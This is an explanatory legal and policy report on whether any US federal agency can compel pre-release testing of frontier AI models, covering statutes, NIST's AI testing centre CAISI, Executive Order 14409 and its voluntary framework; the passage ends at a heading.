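# Whether Any US Federal Agency Can Compel Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Release

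## What it means to compel a test, and where agencies get the power

A handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the country's most capable general-purpose AI models. They test a new model before they release it, and the leading ones have also agreed to let the federal government test it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. If a developer refused, could any federal agency order the test?

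No federal statute gives an agency a clear, general power to order tests of general-purpose AI models before release. Several statutes give an agency part of that power, such as authority to demand a company's records or require an export licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. Thirteen months later, the Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed federal testing requirements as something Congress might consider.

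Analyses of existing statutes differ on how much authority an agency could find in them. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, but sees promise in the Defense Production Act and the export control regulations for achieving part of it. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more pessimistic. They argue that the administration lacks authority to make developers submit to vetting and that the Defense Production Act is unlikely to be a stable basis for it, though they concede that the question is hard to assess until the administration sets out its own reading of the law. These views can both be right, because the memorandum considers whether existing powers could achieve some of the goals of oversight, while Ball and Frazier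 consider whether the President can require the whole system.

The government may also get cooperation that it has no legal power to compel. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models, the Mythos class, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. In August a top official at the National Security Agency (NSA) said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, though the government's testing programme was still voluntary (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A company may comply with a request because it wants federal business or fears something worse, so its compliance doesn't show that the agency would have won in court.

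### Frontier models, release and testing

"Frontier model" has no settled legal meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to "pose severe risks to public safety". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, defines them by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and accepts that this benchmark will move. The comparative definition is more useful for asking what agencies can do. It covers general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time.

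The choice of definition has legal consequences. A power that applied only to dangerous models would be awkward to use, since an agency often can't tell whether a model is dangerous until somebody has tested it. A comparative definition avoids that problem, but someone has to keep updating the cutoff. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 to set up a voluntary framework for early government access, covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

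Deployment, or release, means making the model available to customers or the public. Most developers run the model on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw it later. Others publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and nobody can recall those once people have downloaded them. Release can also happen in stages. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the general public but gave it to a select group of private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. A rule about testing "before release" therefore has to specify which release.

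Pre-deployment testing means measuring what a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before it is deployed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos for hacking ability and, according to Ball and Frazier, found that it could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take people about 20 hours.

How much a tester learns depends on the access the developer gives:

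- With ordinary use, the tester types in requests as a customer would. This shows what the public will get, safeguards included, but a refusal may hide an ability that a determined user could later coax out.
- With safeguards reduced, the tester sees more of what the model can do underneath. The developer usually has to prepare this version, and developers have done so for CAISI.
- With the weights, the tester can run the model on separate machines, retrain it and examine its internal workings. The developer has then handed over its most valuable secret, and a government store of such material would attract thieves.

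An order that required only that a company allow ordinary use of its model would give a government tester much less access than CAISI now gets from willing companies.

### Why an executive order is not enough

A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it, so it must be able to name the provision that allows any order it gives a company. A serious danger doesn't give the agency powers it otherwise lacks. If an agency uses an old statute to regulate a large new field, a court may require especially clear authorization from Congress under the major questions doctrine.

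The President also cannot fill it just by signing an executive order, a written directive used mostly to steer the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary then told the companies' presidents to manage their own mills on the government's behalf. They obeyed under protest and sued.

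Truman's lawyers defended the seizure by citing the President's powers as a whole, including his command of the armed forces, rather than a statute. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the lawyers admitted that it had not met them. They called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Court ruled against them, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He considered keeping labour disputes from stopping production a job for lawmakers, even in wartime. Congress had considered allowing emergency seizures in 1947 and decided against it.

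Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. In the passage that Open Casebook reproduces, Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when the President defies Congress's will. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President acts in "a zone of twilight" where his power is uncertain.

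An executive order telling the Secretary of Commerce to make AI developers submit to tests would have the same structure as Truman's. A President who issued it without statutory authority could argue that Congress has never rejected compulsory AI testing the way it rejected seizure, and that testing a model is less intrusive than taking over a steel mill. Those differences are real and would put the order in Jackson's "zone of twilight," but the government would still need some constitutional power of the President's own that covers a private company's unreleased product. Black's treatment of the military argument suggests that such a power would be hard to find.

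An executive order can bind companies when a statute authorizes it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to impose duties on developers, and any legal force they had came from that Act. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Order 14409 imposes no comparable duties. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a draft leaked in May disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The final version also leaves participation to the developer.

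### Four different powers

"Compelling a test" can mean several things, and a statute that allows one of them may not allow the next.

| Power | What the developer must do | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Hand over facts, documents or test results that already exist | A developer that never ran the test has no result to hand over |
| Test order | Run specified tests itself and report the results | The agency depends on the developer's own work |
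| Access order | Give the government, or an evaluator it chooses, use of the model | The agency needs skilled testers, and the right kind of access |
| Release hold | Keep the model off the market until someone has finished the tests or the model has passed them | A hold produces no information by itself |

An agency with strong power to demand records but no power to order tests can learn a great deal about a careful developer, which will have many evaluations on file, but much less about a careless one. If a developer has never checked whether its model can help someone build a weapon, an order to produce all documents on the subject will yield very little.

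A release hold gives the agency no information about the model, but delay is expensive, so the developer may offer tests that the agency had no power to order. An agency can bargain this way only if it has lawful authority over the release, and the results it gets may come from the bargain rather than from any testing statute.

### How Congress did it for chemicals

Federal law does provide for test orders. One of the clearest examples is in section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (15 U.S.C. 2603), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. Congress declared in the Act's opening section that the companies that make and process a chemical should be responsible for developing information about its effects (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2023).

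EPA can require chemical testing in two ways under U.S. Code section 2603. Under the original one, it must find that a chemical may pose an "unreasonable risk" of harming people's health or the environment, that existing information is insufficient to determine or predict the effects, and that testing is necessary to fill the gap. For a chemical that companies make in substantial quantities, EPA can rely on evidence of substantial human exposure or release into the environment instead of the finding about risk. Congress added the second way in 2016, which lets EPA require new information when it determines that it needs the information for certain tasks, such as a formal risk evaluation.

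The 2016 amendment addressed a problem that also affects danger-based definitions of frontier AI, which is that a regulator may need evidence of danger before it can get the test data that would show it. Before 2016, EPA could compel tests only by making a formal rule, and it had to make findings about a chemical's risk or exposure before it could get the data. In a court brief supporting EPA, Environmental Defense Fund and National Wildlife Federation (2023) complained that the agency rarely had adequate or timely information when it had to make those findings. Congress, which was also dissatisfied with EPA's slow pace, let the agency require tests by order, without first notifying the companies concerned.

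In exchange, EPA must justify any order on the 2016 route in a written statement of need. EPA has to identify the missing information, describe how it used what was already available, explain any use of vertebrate animals and give its reasons for choosing an order over a rule or a consent agreement. The order must name the chemical and the test methods, and for chemicals already on the market it must set a deadline. EPA also has to consider what the methods cost and whether laboratories and staff will be available.

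The companies run and pay for the tests. They can appoint one company among them, or a qualified outside party, to test for all of them. A company can also get an exemption if its tests would duplicate another's, but it must then pay a fair share of the cost. If the companies can't agree on that share, EPA sets it, considering market share and the effect on competition. EPA announces the results in the Federal Register within 15 days of receiving them and makes them public, except for confidential material.

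A company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, which must set it aside if it lacks "substantial evidence in the record taken as a whole". EPA lost the first ruling on an order under the 2016 power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024).

In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test a solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, for long-term effects on earthworms and birds. The companies' trade group, the Vinyl Institute, challenged the bird test, which required feeding the solvent to northern bobwhite quail and measuring their reproduction. Judge Karen Henderson's opinion in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) vacated the order and sent it back to EPA because the public record did not support it. EPA had not explained in the order why data on mammals couldn't stand in for data on birds, and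 it had dismissed alternatives to animal testing in a line or two. Its cost estimate, $288,283, was in a spreadsheet the public could not see. EPA gave the court decent answers on several of these points in a declaration and a brief, but the court held that they came too late, because an agency must defend an order on the reasons it disclosed when it issued the order.

The companies lost on other points. The court held that EPA could choose an order simply because it was quicker than a rule, and that the agency did not first have to show that birds were exposed to the solvent at any particular level. One of the three judges did not join those two parts of the opinion. The court did not deny that EPA can order tests, and even the Vinyl Institute described the bar for reissuing the order as relatively low on its website.

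For AI, the delay is more worrying. More than two years passed between the order and the ruling, and the ruling sent EPA back to redo its paperwork. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a count of six AI model releases in one recent three-month span. A testing power modeled on the chemical one could settle who tests and who pays, yet still produce results long after the release they were meant to precede. The solvent was already in commercial use when EPA ordered the tests, and section 4 does not stop sales while companies carry them out.

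EPA can't use this power to compel testing of AI models, because the Act defines a chemical substance as one "of a particular molecular identity", which software doesn't have.

### A developer that refuses

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and is about to sell the public access to it online. The developer holds no federal contract and does not market the model for diagnosing patients, driving vehicles or any other use that a specialist regulator would oversee. CAISI asks to test the model before release, and the developer refuses.

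This case is deliberately hard. The developer has no government contract that could require testing, and it makes no medical or vehicle claims that would clearly bring its model under the regulators of medical devices or cars. But it sells to consumers, it may have customers abroad, and its model may matter to national defence, so some federal laws still apply. An agency that wanted the test would have to find a law that covers this company and this product, and then show that the law lets it order testing or access to the model, not just demand documents.

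## NIST and its AI testing centre

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and CAISI is its AI testing centre. NIST's statutes let it test AI models and sign agreements with the companies that train them, but they don't let it make a company take part.

### What Congress lets NIST do

Section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code establishes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and lists its functions. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, develops methods for testing materials and equipment, and advises industry and government on technical problems. It also works with private organisations on voluntary consensus standards, which are technical rules agreed by the interested parties that companies may follow or ignore.

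In January 2021, Congress added a section on AI, 278h-1, to the U.S. Code. Under it, NIST's Director may support "best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" on subjects that include safety, auditing and benchmarks. The Director must also develop "a voluntary risk management framework" and write guidance on "voluntary data sharing arrangements" between industry and federal agencies. The framework may not require anyone to use a particular technology product.

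In 2022 Congress added a power for NIST to establish testbeds in coordination with the private sector. Testbeds are controlled settings for finding out what makes an AI system fail or leaves it open to attack. This power comes closest of any in the section to describing CAISI's work, but it does not require developers to submit their models for testing.

NIST's voluntary documents can still acquire legal weight if lawmakers adopt them. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc describes state legislatures that point AI companies towards NIST's risk management framework. But any resulting duty comes from state law, and following a risk management framework is very different from giving a model to a federal tester.

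The opening words of section 272 authorise the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's Director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". A government lawyer could argue that this covers ordering a test that NIST needs, but the rest of the section weakens that argument. The functions it lists are mostly to assist, advise, cooperate and coordinate, and the catch-all at the end of the list of activities covers only activities similar to the others. The section also has no procedure for issuing a test order, no penalty for ignoring one and no way for a company to challenge it. By contrast, when Congress let EPA order chemical tests, it set out what the order must contain and which court would review it.

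### Where NIST can use compulsion

NIST has compulsory powers in one field, the investigation of building failures. Congress granted them in the National Construction Safety Team Act of October 2002, a year after the World Trade Center collapsed. For each investigation, NIST's Director chooses a team that includes at least one NIST employee and some outside experts.

Section 7303 of the same title of the U.S. Code lets team members enter the property where the failure happened, or any property where pieces of the building are located, if they show their credentials and a written notice of their authority. They may inspect design, construction and maintenance records during reasonable hours. They may also test and remove the building's components and materials, but must not interfere unnecessarily with the owner's business.

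Section 7304 also lets the Director subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. Only the Director may sign the subpoena. If the recipient disobeys, the Attorney General can sue in a federal district court, and anyone who defies the court's order can be punished for contempt.

The subpoena is an information demand. The right to enter and test is close to an access order, because NIST's team can examine the thing itself without relying on the owner's account. The Act contains no test order and no equivalent of a release hold.

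All of these powers also apply only after a building has failed. If Congress copied the Act for AI without changing that condition, NIST could investigate a model after it had caused a disaster but still couldn't test one before release.

The Act governing building investigations makes it harder to read an implied power to compel testing into NIST's AI section. Congress amended both in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. It gave building investigations priority over private lawsuits, but it gave NIST its AI testbeds without any right of entry or subpoena power. The omission isn't conclusive, because Congress passed the law a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and most members had probably never considered compulsory testing of AI models. But a court generally needs some statutory text to support such a power, and here the compulsory language covers only buildings.

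### From safety institute to CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST after the President's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute continued after that order ended, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

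Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes earlier predictions that the centre would shift from safety to accelerating AI, but the centre continued to test models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name fits a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's page for the centre doesn't date the change. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) covered the order on September 30, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12, so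 the renaming probably happened in late September or early October.

The centre seems to have been created by officials rather than by statute. NIST's AI section, as it stood in August 2025, doesn't mention it, and the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, cites no law establishing it. Unless Congress stepped in, a future Secretary could presumably close CAISI or give it a different job, much as Lutnick did in 2025.

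The same page describes CAISI as the industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI makes "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluates their models for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and, unlike most regulators, represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

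### What the companies agreed to

The first two agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them on August 29. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, and the two institutes later carried out joint pre-deployment evaluations.

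On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of large American developers with agreements to five. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to suit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals were continuing under updated memoranda.

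NIST's account of the arrangement runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives CAISI use of a model before the public can have it. Developers frequently supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed.
2. CAISI's staff run the evaluations, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. An interagency group of national security specialists, the TRAINS Taskforce, regularly provides feedback.
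3. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings. This matters for weapons and hacking, because a tester may need secret knowledge to write a realistic question or to recognise a dangerous answer.
4. CAISI shares information with the developer, which may then make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

NIST mentions no step at which CAISI approves a model's release. Its announcements also don't make clear whether CAISI ever receives a model's weights or always tests it on the developer's own computers. The classified work may depend heavily on other agencies, since CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to its page.

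By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a substantial record for a voluntary programme, though the total also appears to include models already on the market. NIST didn't break down the total or report how often a result had led a company to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard.

CAISI signed voluntary agreements with three companies in May 2026, but some web pages wrongly claim that federal review of frontier models became mandatory that month. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* described the new deals as building on earlier voluntary ones. It also quoted a software trade group that praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". The confusion may have arisen because the White House was considering an executive order on pre-release testing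 that same week.

### If a developer withdraws

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do. Its wording determines whether a court would enforce it, and many such documents create no enforceable duties. NIST's announcements of the 2024 and 2026 agreements mention no notice period or penalty for leaving.

NIST could try to get a firmer promise through a contract. The AI section of its statute lets the Director make contracts, including cooperative research arrangements, on whatever terms the Director considers appropriate. But a contract would bind only the companies that agreed to sign it. It would also be difficult to enforce, because courts usually award money for a broken contract, and it would be hard to put a dollar value on a test that never took place.

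If a developer pulled out, CAISI would mainly lose early access to the model and the versions with reduced safeguards. It could still test the model after release. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, so CAISI could download them like anyone else. For a model that the developer keeps on its own computers, CAISI could buy only ordinary access, under the seller's terms of use.

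CAISI needs permission to examine an unreleased American model, but not a published Chinese one.

Companies have reasons to keep working with CAISI, including access to testers with classified knowledge. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that the government buys, so a developer that wants to sell to the government may want to stay on good terms with CAISI.

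Developers also have a reason to be careful about what they give CAISI. When Congress asked NIST to support voluntary cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure, it barred federal, state and local agencies, in section 272, from regulating companies with information they share for that purpose. The AI section has no such protection. A developer that gives CAISI a model stripped of its safeguards must rely on the agreement itself or on general trade secret laws, which mostly prevent disclosure and don't stop regulators from acting on the results. The administration's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026 make the worry more concrete, whether or not CAISI's findings played any part in them.

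### Who directs the testers

On October 12, 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to that report, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

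The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former officials, speaking anonymously in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on how formal it is, and both rely on unnamed sources.

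NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Congress authorised up to $93.7 million for all of NIST's work under the AI section in 2025, but an authorisation permits spending without supplying the money. CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lasted four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. NIST's head has filled in since. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

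CAISI's independence has little legal protection, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The AI section of NIST's statute doesn't give the centre a director with a fixed term or its own budget, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the test results. It gives the AI powers to NIST's Director, who works under the Commerce Secretary, who serves at the President's pleasure. The White House could therefore gain considerable influence over CAISI without breaking any rule meant to prevent it.

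Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A better-funded CAISI could test more models, and the public might still learn less about the results.

The new reporting line does not give anyone the power to order a test. Congress never gave NIST that power, so White House staff can't acquire it through NIST, and *Youngstown* is an obstacle to the President creating it himself. The new reporting line could, however, make companies less willing to refuse CAISI's requests. A developer that can fairly comfortably refuse a measurement laboratory may think harder about refusing people who work for the President, whose administration buys AI, controls exports and has already held back one company's models.

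Secrecy makes the effect on CAISI's findings hard for outsiders to judge. While the centre publishes nothing, the developer of a tested model may be the only one outside the government who can tell whether an official account of the results is accurate.

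## The 2026 executive order and the voluntary framework

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 provides a written basis for the White House's requests to see frontier models early. In it, President Trump directed officials to set up a testing programme and invite developers to join. Developers can decline without violating the order.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Secretaries 60 days to set up the programme. The Defense Secretary was to act through the NSA Director, and the Homeland Security Secretary through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. NIST's Director had only a consulting role, on behalf of the Commerce Department. The order doesn't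 mention CAISI by name.

The officials' tasks included developing a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's Director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's Director and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn exactly how its model scored.

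The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the definition. CAISI could test it for biological risks only if the developer agreed.

The officials' other task was to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. For a developer that takes part, it works like this:

1. While a model is still under development, the developer can ask the government whether it meets the definition.
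2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks and insider theft.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Trump did not define "trusted partner". Elsewhere in the order he names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get help from covered models, which gives some idea of whom he had in mind.

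The access period of up to 30 days comes before the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news stories often describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no date for public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the trusted-partner stage has no time limit either, so the government and a developer could in theory keep a model inside a small circle indefinitely. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also give the NSA access for a single afternoon and still comply with the order's wording.

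An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Just Security cites press reports that this length was a major sticking point and that cutting it to 30 days did much to reduce the industry's scepticism. However, testers may need more than a month to find a dangerous ability in an unfamiliar model. The Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in the framework that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

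It also lists the possibility that major developers might decline to take part, which is the gap that matters most here. Every "shall" that requires action in the order applies to an official or an agency, while the order describes what developers "would be able to" do. Developers face no deadline and no penalty for declining. The NSA's Director might conclude from other evidence that a refusing developer's model belonged above the threshold, but under the order that label would impose no duty on the developer. Section 3 contains no demand for information, no order to test a model or give access to it, and no hold on release.

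Taking part may expose developers to more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. If those details leaked, the developer couldn't sue under the order's confidentiality language, because section 5 rules out any right that a private party could enforce against the government. It would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law.

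### The clause about licensing

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models.

This wording governs only what officials may do under section 3, so it is not a general promise that the government won't make developers get approval before a release. Under section 5, nothing in the order is to impair "the authority granted by law" to a department or agency. For example, if an export control statute lets the Commerce Department require a licence, the department can still require one.

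On June 12, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. That is a fair description of the administration's message to the industry, but it is too strong as a reading of the order, because the disclaimer doesn't cover export controls.

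The disclaimer's three terms, licensing, preclearance and permitting, also all refer to requiring permission before release. An agency would arguably not be doing any of these if it ordered a developer to run a test and report the result but left it free to release the model at any time. The agency would still need a statute that allowed the order, and section 3 is not one.

Trump gave up little by including the disclaimer. He issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and named no statute, whereas President Biden's 2023 order had relied on the Defense Production Act. Just Security argues that a compulsory scheme without a plausible statutory basis would have been unlawful and that courts would have stopped it immediately. The claim that it would have been unlawful seems right after *Youngstown*, but the claim that courts would have stopped it assumes that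 a developer would sue rather than comply.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the disclaimer as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and a later order could reopen the possibility if a statute allowed. The analysis makes a better point about the benchmark, noting that a compulsory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous and that Trump told officials to build one. If Congress required testing, the NSA would already have a method, but only for hacking capabilities.

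### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on August 1. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Reports differ on who had seen it by then. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details just before an August 4 meeting with officials. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

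Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting. Officials there said they wouldn't publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event later in the month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

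The document was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists things outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers would learn what the agency considers difficult. Even critics partly agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, conceded that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a company applies, how long a review usually takes or whom to call if it disagrees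 with a result.

Secrecy is also an odd choice for a voluntary programme. People in the industry told Semafor that companies officials hadn't briefed might not opt in, because they wouldn't know what they were joining. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Developers of open models may be particularly disadvantaged. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials largely left them out of the preview. Section 3 relies on a staged release, in which a developer gives its model to the government, then to a few partners and later to everyone else. That suits a company that runs the model on its own computers. A company that publishes its weights can't take them back, so it has more reason than most to want the rules in advance.

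Before the August meeting, Semafor wrote that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Developers had been showing models to the government without it. On July 21, for instance, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated August 3, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) put nine questions to the White House and the Secretaries of State, Treasury and Commerce. They asked what standards the administration used to decide that a model was too risky, which officials made the decision, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

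Two of the senators' questions concerned legal authority. They asked which laws the administration intended to use to restrict a model. They also asked about changes to a model that officials had requested "formally or informally", including cases where officials had raised the prospect of export controls if the company didn't agree. Such a request is voluntary on paper and might never come before a judge. The senators asked how officials recorded these requests and kept them consistent with the laws on public records and agency procedure.

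They also concluded that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework" and encouraged the administration to work with Congress on one. All five accepted that the government may have been responding to real security concerns, but they objected to its method.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objected in October to the NSA's double role because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The public wouldn't know if the threshold were so high that dangerous models went unexamined, or so low that it covered harmless ones.

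It proposed two changes. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as independent assessors. These centres are private or university-run organisations that do long-term technical work for the government under contracts that restrict their other work. They don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have staff and secure buildings. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking the security of cloud services.

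Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a power company could then check whether it was eligible, which it cannot do at present. If officials currently leave out a company they dislike, the company has no standard to cite in response.

The plan would make the assessors independent of the developers but less so of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that the benchmark is wrong. Another review would also take up some of the 30 days. Still, a second technical opinion from people with security clearances would be better than none, and officials could probably arrange it without waiting for Congress.

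Neither change would affect a developer that refuses to take part. They would make the results more credible, and perhaps make joining more attractive.

### The request about British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, Politico reported on September 24, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

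Koopman (2026) reported the next day, in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic hadn't given Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute. The company said access was initially limited to US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen it. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

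The sequence resembles section 3, under which the US government sees a model first and trusted partners see it afterwards. But section 3 doesn't restrict whom a developer may show its model to. The reports mention a request but no legal order, though Anthropic seems to have complied anyway.

The policy lasted only a few weeks after it became public. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so developers could again give the British institute early access without getting into trouble with Washington (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Repealing a rule would have required a formal process and reasons that a court could review, but officials can drop a request as quickly as they made it, and they can make it again.

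### The September accord

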